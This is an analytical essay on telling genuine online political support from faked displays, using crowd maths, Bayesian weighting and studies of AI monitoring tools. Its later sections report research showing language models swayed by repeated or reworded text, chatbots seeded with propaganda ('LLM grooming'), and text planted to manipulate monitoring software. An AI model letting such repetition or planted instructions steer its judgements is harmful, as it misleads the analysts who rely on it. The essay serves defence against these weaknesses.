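If a rally is held in a square of 250 by 120 metres, and a stage and some trees take up a fifth of it, the crowd has 24,000 square metres to stand in. With 2.4 people per square metre in a dense third of that space and one per square metre in the rest, the crowd is 8,000 × 2.4 + 16,000 × 1, or about 35,000. An organiser's claim of half a million would require 21 people on every square metre, about four times the density at which crushes become a danger. People come and go, so if the rally lasts six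 hours and the average person stays for two, total attendance could be three times the number present at a steady peak, but that is still only about 105,000.

Estimates of crowd size go wrong mainly on density, because a low camera makes a thin crowd look solid. An overhead picture is better if the observer knows when it was taken.

AI has made pictures of crowds less trustworthy, as the invented crowds around Burkina Faso's Ibrahim Traoré show. Distorted faces and hands still give away some fakes, but this test becomes less reliable as the software improves. It is safer to check whether the event left other traces. An observer can look for an earlier copy of the picture, check the buildings against maps and the shadows and weather against the stated time, and look for footage from people with no connection to the organisers. A crowd of thirty thousand in a city centre also stops traffic,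 fills trains and disrupts shops, and people will have complained about it. If all the footage comes from one account, the observer should treat the crowd as unconfirmed.

People in a real crowd may not have come willingly. Governments can order teachers and civil servants to attend and check that they came, and parties can offer transport, lunch or a day's wage. Hired buses and identical placards suggest organisation, but parties with genuine support hire buses too. Asking a few participants what would have happened if they had stayed at home is more useful. Five thousand people who march when the police may shoot are better evidence of feeling than fifty thousand who attend safely on an afternoon off, although they do not show what the rest of the country thinks.

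### Interviews and local observers

Diplomats, journalists and aid workers also learn about opinion by talking to people. Interviews can show whether people outside the capital have heard of a leader, which hashtags cannot, and why people like or distrust that leader. They cannot show what percentage of the population holds each view. Observers tend to meet educated people who speak a foreign language, often through someone with a stake in what those people say. Officials may also be listening, as on the Xinjiang tours.

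Remote interviews carry a newer risk because a synthetic persona can now hold a conversation on a video call. Meeting in person, or being introduced by someone who has known the interviewee for years, removes most of that risk.

Local reporters and election monitors know the place better than any visitor, but they read the same feeds as everyone else. When a correspondent writes that a leader's popularity is soaring, an observer should ask whether the correspondent travelled around the country or only read posts online. A report based only on those posts adds no evidence of support beyond them.

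### When two sources confirm each other

Two sources confirm each other only if one actor could not easily have produced both. Suppose a popular leader would get a favourable opt-in poll 80 per cent of the time, and an unpopular one would get it 5 per cent of the time if nobody interfered. The poll's likelihood ratio is then 16, which is strong evidence of popularity. But a campaign that has already faked a hashtag may well stuff a poll too. If an unpopular leader's campaign would do so 80 per cent of the time, a favourable poll is about as likely for either leader, and the ratio falls to about 1.

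Observers can test whether two sources are independent by asking who could have produced both and how much it would have cost. A hashtag, an online poll and a rally video count as one source if the same accounts spread all three. So do a state television report of a vast crowd and a survey by a firm that the state licenses. In the Indian Chronicles operation, fake outlets and a news agency appeared to corroborate one another for years. Simulated polls also fail this test. The polling site 50+1 (2026) argues that they tend to draw on the same public text and earlier polls, and that generating 50,000 artificial respondents instead of 500 adds no information about the public.

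A survey run independently of an online display of support can still be influenced by it. In *Endogenous Popularity*, Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues ran experiments within four surveys in Russia and found that changing what people were told about Putin's popularity changed how many said they supported him. A successful display could therefore raise a leader's score in an honest survey a month later. A survey taken before the display began avoids this problem.

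Evidence is especially useful when it goes against the interests of whoever controls it. Police in an authoritarian state have a strong incentive to undercount an opposition rally, so if they report 20,000 people, an observer can take that figure as a minimum.

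## Deciding how much weight the signal deserves

After checking the accounts and the evidence from outside the platforms, an observer still has to decide how much weight to give the apparent online support in the final judgement. It helps to state that weight in numbers, because a minister who reads "treat with caution" cannot tell whether to ignore the apparent support or believe half of it.

### How far a display should move belief

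Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that most people in a country back a certain leader. This starting belief, called a prior, might rest on an old survey or on how similar movements have done elsewhere. If most people do, a large online display of support appears 80 per cent of the time. It may fail to appear because supporters are offline or afraid. If most people do not, a determined minority still produces one 5 per cent of the time.

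In 1,000 such cases, the leader has majority support in 300, and 240 of those produce a display. Another 35 displays come from the 700 cases without majority support. So when an observer sees a display, the leader has majority support in 240 of 275 cases, or 87 per cent.

Language models make displays of support easier to fake, which raises the 5 per cent. If a small team with a language model would produce a display for an unpopular leader 60 per cent of the time, 420 of the 700 cases have one. The majority is then real in 240 of the 660 cases with a display, so belief rises only from 30 per cent to 36. The likelihood ratio falls from 16 (0.8 divided by 0.05) to 1.33 (0.8 divided by 0.6).

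| Chance of a display without majority support | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a display | Belief after no display |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 | 87% | 8% |
| 20% | 4 | 63% | 10% |
| 60% | 1.33 | 36% | 18% |
| 80% | 1 | 30% | 30% |

The last column shows how belief changes when no display appears. If displays appear 60 per cent of the time even when a leader lacks support, seeing one raises belief by 6 points and seeing none lowers it by 12. Seeing none is the stronger evidence because a popular leader would usually have some visible following.

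That reasoning fails where supporters cannot speak freely. Suppose fear or an internet shutdown cuts the chance of a display under majority support from 0.8 to 0.2, while the chance of a faked display without majority support stays at 0.05. An observer who starts out 30 per cent confident of majority support would then drop only to 27 per cent if no display appears, but rise to 63 per cent if one does.

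The 60 per cent is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. An observer can get it by multiplying the chance that somebody tries to fake support by the chance that they manage a display this large. If these are 75 and 80 per cent, the result is 60. Generative AI mainly raises the chance of managing it. The chance that somebody tries depends on who would gain. For a campaign to repair a rural road, that chance may be close to zero, so a burst of posts about the road is still good evidence that people want it repaired.

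Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that support is real by how many times as likely that evidence is under real support as under faked support. A belief of 30 per cent means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. An online display that is 1.33 times as likely under real support raises the odds to 0.57, which is a belief of 36 per cent. If a check for fabrication clears 95 per cent of genuine displays and 80 per cent of modern fakes, passing it multiplies the odds by 1.19 and raises belief to 40 per cent. A strike that is five times as likely under real support would then raise belief to 77 per cent, provided the campaign could not have staged the strike.

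### A measured collapse

Nobody has measured how far the likelihood ratio of a political hashtag has fallen, but economists have measured something similar in hiring. A cover letter tailored to the job used to be a sign of a good worker, because writing one took effort. On 19 April 2023, the online labour market Freelancer.com gave workers on its more expensive membership plans a tool that wrote a tailored letter in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, compared applications for more than 100,000 jobs before and after the tool's launch. The correlation between tailoring and hearing back from the employer fell by 52 per cent.

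The correlation also fell for letters that workers wrote without the tool. Employers could not tell which letters were which, so they discounted them all, and workers who had put effort into their letters lost some of the benefit. Posts by a politician's genuine supporters are discounted in the same way once observers learn how little effort a post takes.

Employers then relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with callbacks rose by 22 per cent. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. Observers who rely on past votes and registered parties instead of hashtags may similarly overlook new movements.

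*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used data from the same platform and found that tailoring had predicted whether a worker would finish the job, but no longer did after language models spread. In a simulated market where written applications carried no information, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. The simulation is an extreme case, and Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or job completion after the real tool arrived. Employers also have an advantage over foreign ministries because they soon find out whether the worker was any good.

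### Taking the fakes out of the total

A likelihood ratio treats the display as something that either happened or did not. An observer who knows what share of accounts is favourable can go further. Suppose 70 per cent of the accounts discussing a leader are favourable, and a share f of all the accounts is both fake and favourable. Removing the fakes takes f away from the favourable accounts and from the total, which leaves

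real support = (0.70 − f) / (1 − f).

If 700 of 1,000 accounts are favourable and 200 of those 700 are fake, 500 of the remaining 800 are favourable, or 62.5 per cent. If 400 are fake, 300 of the remaining 600 are favourable, which is half, so the claim of majority support fails. Statisticians call the error rate at which a conclusion fails its breakdown point. *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (2017) traces the formal idea to Joel Horowitz and Charles Manski, and notes that later work extended it to any claim about a population. For the claim that most real accounts are favourable, the breakdown point is twice the observed favourable share minus one. If 55 per cent of accounts are favourable, the claim fails once a tenth of all accounts are fake.

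The breakdown point is useful because the observer rarely knows f. If the checks for fabrication put f between 5 and 30 per cent, support among the genuine accounts lies between 57 and 68 per cent, which is a majority throughout. If the observer cannot rule out 45 per cent, the majority is no longer certain. The upper end of the range for f matters most and is also the hardest to establish, because detectors can miss most modern fakes.

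We have assumed so far that every fake account favours the leader. Horowitz and Manski (1992), in *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data*, worked out what an analyst can conclude knowing only the largest possible share of bad data. If the observed share is Q and at most λ of the data is bad, the true share lies between (Q − λ) / (1 − λ) and Q / (1 − λ), with these limits capped at 0 and 100 per cent. If 70 per cent of accounts are favourable and up to 20 per cent are fake, the true share is between 62.5 and 87.5 per cent. The upper limit applies if the full 20 per cent are hostile accounts planted by a rival.

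This range applies when the fakes are mixed in with real accounts and can be discarded. Hijacked accounts can't be discarded, because each has an owner whose real opinion still counts. For these accounts, Horowitz and Manski's range is Q − λ to Q + λ, or 50 to 90 per cent in the example. The low end is the case in which 200 of the 700 favourable accounts are hijacked and all 200 owners oppose the leader.

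The formula also gives the wrong answer if f is a share of accounts but support is measured in posts. If 20 per cent of accounts are fake and each posts five times as often as a real one, fakes write 56 per cent of the posts. If 83 per cent of posts are in favour, setting f to 0.20 gives real support of 79 per cent, while setting it to 0.56 gives the correct figure, 62.5 per cent. In the invented campaign by thirty people, 60,000 of the 80,000 posts were fake and 70,000 were favourable, so f was 0.75 and the formula recovers the 50 per cent that the observer would have seen without the campaign.

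None of this turns accounts into citizens, because the views of people who are offline remain unknown.

### Counting independent voices

Real people who repeat one another add less information than their numbers suggest. Survey statisticians deal with the same problem when they interview many people in one village, since neighbours tend to think alike, and their correction also gives the effective number of voices. If n posts fall into groups of size g, and posts in the same group have a correlation of r, then

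effective number = n / (1 + (g − 1) × r).

A correlation of 0 means that posts in a group are no more alike than posts in different groups, and 1 means that all posts in a group take the same side. If 10,000 posts fall into 50 groups of 200 with a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 100 independent opinions, which is 10,000 divided by 1 + 199 × 0.5, or 100.5. If 70 per cent of the posts are favourable, the margin of error is about 9 points either way. Treating them as 10,000 separate opinions would give a margin of less than 1 point.

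More posts from the same sources add very little information. If the 50 groups double their output to 20,000 posts, the effective number rises from 99.5 to 99.8, and it cannot pass 100, which is the number of groups divided by the correlation. Even a slight correlation of 0.05 would make the original 10,000 posts equivalent to only about 900 independent voices.

The formula depends on grouping the accounts correctly. Suppose a language model varies the wording so well that the analyst's software splits the 50 sources into 500 groups of 20 accounts. The same posts would then seem to represent about 950 voices, nearly ten times too many. An analyst should therefore calculate the figure with several groupings, including a pessimistic one that puts all accounts pushing the same line in one group.

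A display of support can also mislead when every post is genuine and independent, because people choose whether to post. Suppose a country has 20 million adults, half of whom back a leader. Supporters are slightly more eager, so 57 in every 10,000 post about the leader, against 43 in every 10,000 opponents. Of the 100,000 people who post, 57 per cent are supporters, which overstates the leader's support by 7 points. A random sample of about 50 people would have a typical error of the same size. *Missing data as data* gives the general formula for the worth of a self-selected sample, which depends on the share of the population in it and on the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion. In this example the correlation is only 0.01.

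During India's Covid-19 vaccination campaign in 2021, survey estimates of how many adults had received a first dose could be checked against official records. According to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a self-selected survey with a median of 25,000 respondents was off by 37 per cent on average, while a designed survey with a median of 2,700 was off by 14 per cent. The larger survey also had a narrower margin of error, which made its less accurate estimates look more reliable.

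An observer should not use both the effective number and the likelihood ratio to discount a display for the same fault. Someone who has put the chance of a faked display at 60 per cent has already allowed for fakery in the resulting 36 per cent probability of majority support, so cutting that figure again because a fifth of the accounts look fake would count the same suspicion twice. The likelihood ratio suits cases where the observer knows little beyond the fact that something is trending, while the subtraction and the count of voices are better suited to accounts that somebody has examined.

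### When campaigns respond to the weight

All these calculations treat the amount of faking as fixed. It isn't, because campaigns fake more when observers pay more attention. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, analysed this problem for web searches, credit scores and school tests, and their model fits political support well. In it the observer sees a signal

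x = η + mβγ.

Here x is the support visible online, and η (eta) is the support that would be visible if nobody had a reason to fake it. The observer gives the signal a weight of β (beta). Each movement has its own capacity and willingness to fake, γ (gamma), and m measures how easily anyone can inflate the signal. The faked part of x, mβγ, grows with β because a movement gains more from faking when the observer gives the signal more weight.

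Suppose m is 1 and the weight is 0.5. A movement with genuine support of 40 and a faking capacity of 20 produces a signal of 40 + 0.5 × 20, or 50. A movement with genuine support of 30 and a faking capacity of 40 also produces a signal of 50. An observer who knew both capacities could subtract 10 from the first signal and 20 from the second to recover each movement's genuine support. If all movements had a capacity of 20, the observer could subtract 10 every time, even for an unknown movement. The information is lost because capacity varies and the observer can't see it.

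If the observer gives the signals full weight, they become 60 and 70, and the less popular movement looks more popular. The signals are accurate at zero weight, at 40 and 30, but only because the observer is ignoring them.

The best weight depends on k = mσγ/ση, where σγ and ση are the standard deviations of faking capacity and genuine support across movements. At k = 1, faking would vary as much as genuine support if observers gave the signal full weight. The equations below assume that genuine support and faking capacity are uncorrelated.

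An observer who looks at signals that campaigns have already produced should weight them by the share of their variation that comes from genuine support. That share is 1 / (1 + k²β²). If campaigns correctly expect this weight, β must equal the share, which rearranges to

β + k²β³ = 1.

An observer who can choose a weight in advance and keep to it does better with a smaller one. The average squared error, as a fraction of the error from ignoring the signal, is (1 − β)² + k²β⁴. The first term is the genuine support that the observer misses by giving the signal less than full weight. The second is the faked support that gets through. It grows very fast because a higher weight both attracts more faking and passes more of it into the estimate. The error is smallest when

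β + 2k²β³ = 1.

| Observer's approach | Weight at k = 1 | Remaining error | Weight at k = 3 | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the signal | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| Commits to the best weight | 0.59 | 29% | 0.33 | 56% |
| Uses the best weight after the fact | 0.68 | 32% | 0.40 | 60% |
| Trusts the signal fully | 1 | 100% | 1 | 900% |

When k = 1, an observer who fully trusts the signal does exactly as badly as one who ignores it, and when k = 3, nine times as badly. Most of the improvement comes from discounting the signal at all, and committing to a weight in advance, rather than choosing it after the fact, reduces error by only another three or four points.

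Nobody knows k for a real country, so the effect of a wrong guess matters more than the exact weight, and the lower weight is safer when in doubt. An observer who uses 0.59 when k is really 3 ends up with 126 per cent of the error from ignoring the signal. One who uses 0.33 when k is really 1 ends up with 46 per cent, which is worse than the 29 per cent the ideal weight would give but still much better than ignoring the signal.

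Observers can estimate the weight by checking how well the online followings of past movements predicted the results of later honest votes. Frankel and Kartik call an observer "naive" for doing this with data from before anyone had a reason to fake support, since in their model such data always lead to full weight. Records from before generative AI would make observers too trusting in the same way.

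Generative AI makes faking easier, which raises m, but it does not necessarily raise k. It also gives poor movements some of the tools that once belonged to states, which could narrow the differences in capacity. If every movement inflated its support equally, observers could correct for it. But movements still differ in money, scruples and number of volunteers, so they are unlikely to become completely equal in their capacity to fake support.

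Popularity and faking capacity may also be related. If unpopular movements fake more, with a correlation of −0.5 in the equations at k = 1, the best committed weight falls only from 0.59 to 0.56, but the remaining error rises from 29 to 43 per cent. With a correlation of +0.5, as when popular movements also have the most volunteers, the error falls to 15 per cent. Knowing who tends to fake is therefore more useful for judging how far to trust the estimate than for choosing the weight.

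### Rivals, single events and observers who cannot commit

The model has one campaign facing one observer, but many countries have several rival campaigns. Even when rivals plant equal numbers of fake accounts, the fakes pull the percentage in favour towards an even split. Suppose that 700 of 1,000 accounts are favourable and that each side has planted 100. The real accounts are then 600 for and 200 against, so 75 per cent of them are in favour, compared with the 70 per cent the observer sees.

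Economists have also asked whether a rival keeps a biased source honest. Vaccari (2021), in *Competition in Signaling*, studied two opposed senders who both know the truth and face larger penalties for bigger lies. The receiver learns everything in some outcomes, but Vaccari found these implausible. Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, compared one sender with two and found that adding an opponent helps the receiver if that opponent faces a large enough penalty for lying. An exiled party with a reputation to protect may therefore be a useful check on a government's claims. A second anonymous bot network risks almost nothing and may only add its own distortions. *Timely Persuasion with Opposing Senders* (2026) divides a fixed budget between two opponents and finds that the receiver gains in some outcomes and does no better than by default in others.

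It may be unclear which side is behind a fake message. In *Troll Farms* (Denter and Ginzburg, 2024), a sender who wants the government to win sends favourable messages to the government's opponents and hostile ones to its supporters, so that real bad news becomes less believable. The sender also leaves some genuine messages in place even when it could freely replace them. The theory is about voters, but an analyst studying a foreign country could also be misled by assuming that every hostile fake comes from the opposition.

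The assumption that campaigns know the observer's weight is weakest in a sudden crisis, when they have to guess it. If a campaign expects full trust and fakes accordingly, the observer's best weight is 1 / (1 + k²), which is 0.5 at k = 1 and 0.1 at k = 3. These are lower than both discounted weights in the table, because a campaign that expects full trust fakes more than one that expects a discount. Campaigns aimed at local voters also ignore what a foreign ministry thinks. In both cases, the observer should estimate how much of the signal is fake, and gains nothing by committing to a low weight in advance.

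Long relationships make the problem worse. *Learning from Manipulable Signals* (Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues, 2021) models an investor who watches a start-up's reported performance and can withdraw only at random moments. A bad start-up inflates its reports most when the investor is about to leave, so impressive results often come just before the relationship ends. When both sides are very patient and the investor cannot commit to a rule, the investor learns nothing useful from the reports. A movement that has sought foreign recognition for years resembles that start-up, so a surge of online enthusiasm when a ministry is about to decide deserves less weight than the same surge when no decision is near.

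Even with better detection, observers still need to commit to a standard in advance. Si and Zhou (2026), in *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling*, studied an institution that approves or rejects applicants using an imperfect test. When the test is already accurate, making it more accurate can leave the institution worse off, because applicants who fake their way to a good score can be surer that it will get them approved. The harm disappears if the institution sets a demanding standard beforehand and sticks to it.

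Ministries find it hard to keep to a weight lower than the data would justify. An analyst who set the weight at 0.59 will notice that the resulting data would justify 0.74, and colleagues will ask why the office is ignoring good information. Competition adds to the pressure. Frankel and Kartik expect colleges competing for students to use test scores as fully as they can, and governments and newspapers competing to read a crisis first have a similar incentive. A ministry can at least write down its weight before the next display appears and require a reason for changing it. That protects the office from being swayed by a vivid trend, but it deters campaigns only if their organizers know about the rule.

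### Whether to ignore social media altogether

If a display moves an observer's belief only from 30 per cent to 36, there are good arguments for ignoring it. Attention rewards faking, and nobody has a reason to buy hashtags to influence an office known to disregard them. A small weight is also hard to keep small. The Flemish journalists who rated polls as more representative than Twitter still changed their estimates most in response to a handful of tweets, so analysts who intend to give a trend a tenth of full weight may end up giving it half. The time might also be better used for a telephone survey.

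In the model, giving the signal some weight is still better than giving it none. When the weight is near zero, the error from faking is tiny because it depends on the fourth power of the weight, while the gain from using the signal is much larger. At k = 3, a weight of only 0.1 removes 19 per cent of the error and lets in almost no faked support. Even at k = 10, where faking could overwhelm the signal, the best committed weight is 0.16 and removes 23 per cent. *Waiting for Fake News* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about a single decision. In its model, a decision-maker waits for news from someone who may be inventing it, and favourable news can still be informative enough to reverse the decision-maker's initial view.

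If observers ignored every display that contains fakes, rivals could also easily discredit real support. A government, for example, could plant crude bots in an opposition hashtag. A few fakes change the measured level of support only slightly. If 70 per cent of the accounts in a display are favourable, and 5 per cent of all the accounts are favourable fakes, support among the real accounts is still about 68 per cent.

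Observers would lose the most by ignoring online opinion in repressive countries, where surveys are scarce and people may lie to interviewers. *From Keywords to Clusters* (2025), a study of YouTube comments on the 2024 US election, argues that anonymity can make people less likely to censor themselves online. However, many people in repressive countries also fear surveillance of their phones, and anonymity also hides fake accounts. Still, an observer who discards the posts of people who are afraid to answer a pollster may be left with only the government's account.

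Much of the disagreement disappears once observers separate the number of posts from their content. *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (2026) warns that frequent posters can dominate what is visible, and that nobody should read such data as a direct estimate of how common a view is without calibration or careful caveats. This is a reason to distrust percentages, but observers can still check a post reporting a massacre, a closed road or a new grievance, however many people shared it. The tweets about Axum, for example, were a valuable reason to investigate even though they were nearly useless as a count of Ethiopian opinion.

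Zero is the right weight for the count itself in three situations. The first is when a capable campaign would produce the display whether or not the support existed, which makes the likelihood ratio 1. The second is when the only question is whether a majority exists and the fake share could plausibly exceed the breakdown point. The third is when an office has repeatedly tried and failed to keep the weight small. In other situations, a low weight fixed before the display appears works better than trusting the count or ignoring it.

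## Using AI monitoring tools without being misled by them

An office that has decided in advance how much weight to give online support still needs a measure of that support, which now usually comes from software. An AI monitor collects posts, labels them and writes a summary that an analyst can paste into a briefing. Each of these stages can let in faked support and discard the details that would reveal it.

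### From posts to a paragraph

The monitor first downloads posts that match chosen keywords or hashtags. This usually gives a sample of posts, not of people, so someone who posts a hundred times makes up about a hundred times as much of the sample as someone who posts once. A search for a campaign's own hashtag may find little except the campaign's own posts. EODS's *Digital Toolkit*, the guide for the European Union's election observation missions, therefore has analysts ask first how many people are online, how many use each platform and which language dominates. If the tool saves only the text and date of each post, nobody can later work out how many accounts wrote them.

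Next, the monitor filters out spam, irrelevant posts and duplicates. Removing duplicates stops copied text from inflating the count, but it also hides the copying. If a tool reduces 5,000 identical posts to one without reporting it, the analyst never learns about the campaign. The filter also misses reworded posts. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested a standard duplicate finder on 200 news articles. It matched 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded.

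A classifier then labels each remaining post as favourable, hostile or neutral. "Favourable" is the correct label for a fake post praising a leader, so a more accurate classifier doesn't correct for faked support. In the invented campaign by thirty people, a perfect classifier would still have rated 88 per cent of the posts as favourable.

The monitor also groups posts by theme. If one office runs a campaign praising a leader's honesty, economic plans and appeal to the young, its posts will fall under three themes, which can look like a broad coalition. Posts on the same theme may also come from different sources.

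Finally, a language model writes the summary, often from a selection of posts. *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026) describes a method that labels posts by sentiment, topic and emotion, picks a small sample balanced across the labels and summarises it with a model. On product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts on X, the method covered more topics than random sampling and cut the text to be processed by a factor of ten to a hundred. But the sample is balanced only across the posts collected, so a campaign can gain space in the summary by inventing themes if each theme gets an equal share, or by posting more if shares follow volume.

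AI summaries also tend to neglect minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of 1,000 opinions on tariffs. They captured the views of people who considered themselves a minority less well than those of everyone else, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between randomly chosen groups was at most 0.002. When a campaign writes most of the posts, genuine users become the minority, and a summary may neglect them in the same way.

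One remedy is to count opinions before summarising them. In *REFER* (2025), one AI agent counts how often each opinion appears, another writes the summary, a third checks it against the counts and a fourth corrects it. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) warns that smaller models may struggle with the counting. The checking is also doubtful, since in the deliberation study the correlation between general-purpose models' ratings of summaries and people's ratings never exceeded 0.4. Even perfect counts would measure only posts, so a summary that "users support the leader" could match them without showing whether those users are 9,000 people, or 6,000 people and one office posting the rest.

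### How language models respond to repetition

Repetition can also affect the model that writes the summary. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, place or organisation, and asked which fact was right. Most models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media users. But when two social media users supplied the same table, all 13 chose it over the government's, an average shift of 34 percentage points. The shift was 30 points when a single user supplied the table twice. When both users' names appeared above one copy of the table, the shift was only 6 points, and the models still preferred the government source. So repeating the text mattered far more than the number of people behind it. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough.

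This suggests that a monitoring tool should use software to count the accounts that posted a message, and give the model one copy of the message instead of hundreds. The tool should also leave out follower numbers, because the models favoured social media accounts with more followers, and campaigns can buy followers.

Repetition can sway AI models even when the repeated text is reworded. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) collected 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and web documents on both sides, then gave four models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answers. Paraphrases of a single document changed one Gemini 2.5 model's answer in 76 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for separate documents. The other three models showed the same pattern, with gaps of 6 to 9 points. Separate documents were more persuasive than paraphrases when there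 were only one or two. Starting with one document from each side made all the models harder to sway and reduced the advantage of paraphrases in the largest model. Monitors should therefore include dissenting posts when they ask a model for a judgement.

Metales and colleagues tested whether models notice that several reports share one source. They asked four models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true, and presented the claims in reports attributed to invented news outlets. When the models saw the claims without a report, they accepted at most 1 per cent of them.

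| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three differently worded reports | Three identical reports and a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro responded most to the note, but it still accepted every claim that came in three wordings. The note also made it reject every true claim about invented people, so it was treating the note as a warning rather than counting sources. An observer who labels a hashtag "possibly coordinated" before asking for a summary might similarly get one that dismisses genuine supporters along with the fakes.

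The way a monitoring tool groups posts can also affect its results. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) gave four small models the same 160 words either as one record or as four. Splitting one source into four records raised the probability of the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. A tool that groups posts badly can therefore exaggerate a campaign or understate a real movement, even if the model reads the same words.

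These experiments tested models from 2024 and 2025, many of them small, mostly on questions of fact. Newer models may be harder to sway, and questions about public opinion may produce different errors, so an office has to measure the effect in its own tool.

### Content seeded in bulk

Analysts also ask chatbots and search assistants about a leader's popularity. These tools draw on web pages, which campaigns can also mass-produce. The best-known case is the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that mostly republish Russian state media and influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that it seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at human readers, a tactic known as LLM grooming. Some developers have responded by excluding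 the sites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose training data left out domains sanctioned under EU law, including the network's.

Researchers disagree about how well grooming chatbots with propaganda works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false stories from the pro-Russian Pravda network and reported that they repeated the stories 33 per cent of the time. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* notes that the chatbots gave no substantive answer in another 18 per cent of cases and that NewsGuard did not publish results for each chatbot.

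In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a much lower rate. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions based on Kremlin claims, repeating each question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported a false claim and 34 (8 per cent) cited the network, nearly all of them from Copilot. Only four of the 34 used the network's pages to support a false claim. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of questions, for using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. A brief check by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) also found little sign of grooming, though its writer called the check anecdotal.

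The choice of questions explains part of the gap. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the 34 citations came from NewsGuard's own questions and from others about details that only the network had covered. Questions about broad, widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers blame data voids, which are subjects with so few good sources that a chatbot uses whatever it finds. Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, argues that claims can reach AI answers through these voids whether they were seeded deliberately or simply repeated across fringe sites.

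Little-known exiles and provincial movements are often data voids, topics with little reliable information online, so a chatbot's low average error rate should not reassure an analyst who asks about one. Neither audit included questions about popularity. Of the 30 answers that cited the network without supporting its claims, a third presented its pages as part of "conflicting reports", which can make an invented claim look like one side of a real debate. When a chatbot's answer describes a leader as widely popular, an analyst should open the pages it cites. If they repeat the campaign's claims, the answer does not independently confirm them.

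### What to require of a monitor

Liu and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the origin of posts from their text alone, since two identical sets of posts can come from different sources. A monitor should therefore store each post's text, link, exact time and account, and the date the account was created. These records could endanger people in a repressive country, so the office should replace account names with codes and limit who can reverse them. Posts may also contain text meant to manipulate the software that reads them, so the tool must treat everything it collects as data and never as instructions.

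The tool should group posts by likely origin before counting them or asking a model for a judgement. Metales and colleagues tested this on 15,084 real news articles into which they had inserted false claims. When given every report, the language model phi4 accepted 57 to 67 per cent of the false claims. When given one report from each group of copies, it accepted 9 per cent of the false claims spread by plain copying and 14 per cent of those spread by rewording. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points.

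To find the reworded copies, the researchers checked what share of the names, dates and figures in a report did not appear in an earlier report on the same subject. If the share was below 40 per cent, they treated the later report as a copy. This caught 91 per cent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports. The rule would work badly on short posts because it treats a text with no names or figures as a copy, so thousands of people writing "we want change" would be counted as one. Account and time data therefore matter more for posts than for news.

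Counting the groups of copies a tool finds isn't enough to tell how many independent sources a claim has. A tool that finds each copy 92 per cent of the time will miss at least one of ten copies 57 per cent of the time (1 − 0.92¹⁰), and the missed copy will look like a second source. An office that accepts any claim with two sources would then accept more than half of the claims that one source had copied ten times.

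The report should therefore give separate counts of posts, accounts and groups. Suppose that, in the invented campaign, 12,000 ordinary people wrote the 20,000 genuine posts and half of them favoured the leader.

| What the tool counts | Total | Favourable | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 80,000 | 70,000 | 88% |
| Accounts | 15,000 | 9,000 | 60% |
| Groups, if it finds the whole campaign | 12,001 | 6,001 | 50% |
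| Groups, if it splits the campaign into 500 | 12,500 | 6,500 | 52% |

A 28-point gap between posts and accounts is worth investigating. Here, even grouping accounts poorly comes closer to the truth than counting each one separately, though it would do worse if it merged genuine supporters.

The report should also give a range for the share of fake accounts. In this example, if 5 to 25 per cent of accounts are favourable fakes, genuine support is between 47 and 58 per cent. The summary should state that range of support and add that the data cannot show whether most of these users support the leader.

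Software should decide when to report "cannot tell", because a model may not choose that answer itself. When Metales and colleagues allowed phi4 to answer "unsure", it did so for 68 per cent of the false claims after one report, but for only 4 per cent after three copies of it. Most of the models that Schuster and colleagues tested seldom chose "can't be answered", even though the tables could not settle the question. A simple rule is to print "cannot tell" whenever the range includes 50 per cent.

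Every claim in the summary should link to the posts behind it. The software must record those links as it groups the posts, because a model's later account of its reasons is unreliable. Naphade asked a large Llama model which document had most influenced its answer, then checked by removing the documents one at a time. The model was right on 26 per cent of 200 questions. EODS asks missions to support their findings with verifiable data and reproducible methods. For an AI monitoring tool, that means keeping the collected posts and recording the model's version and instructions.

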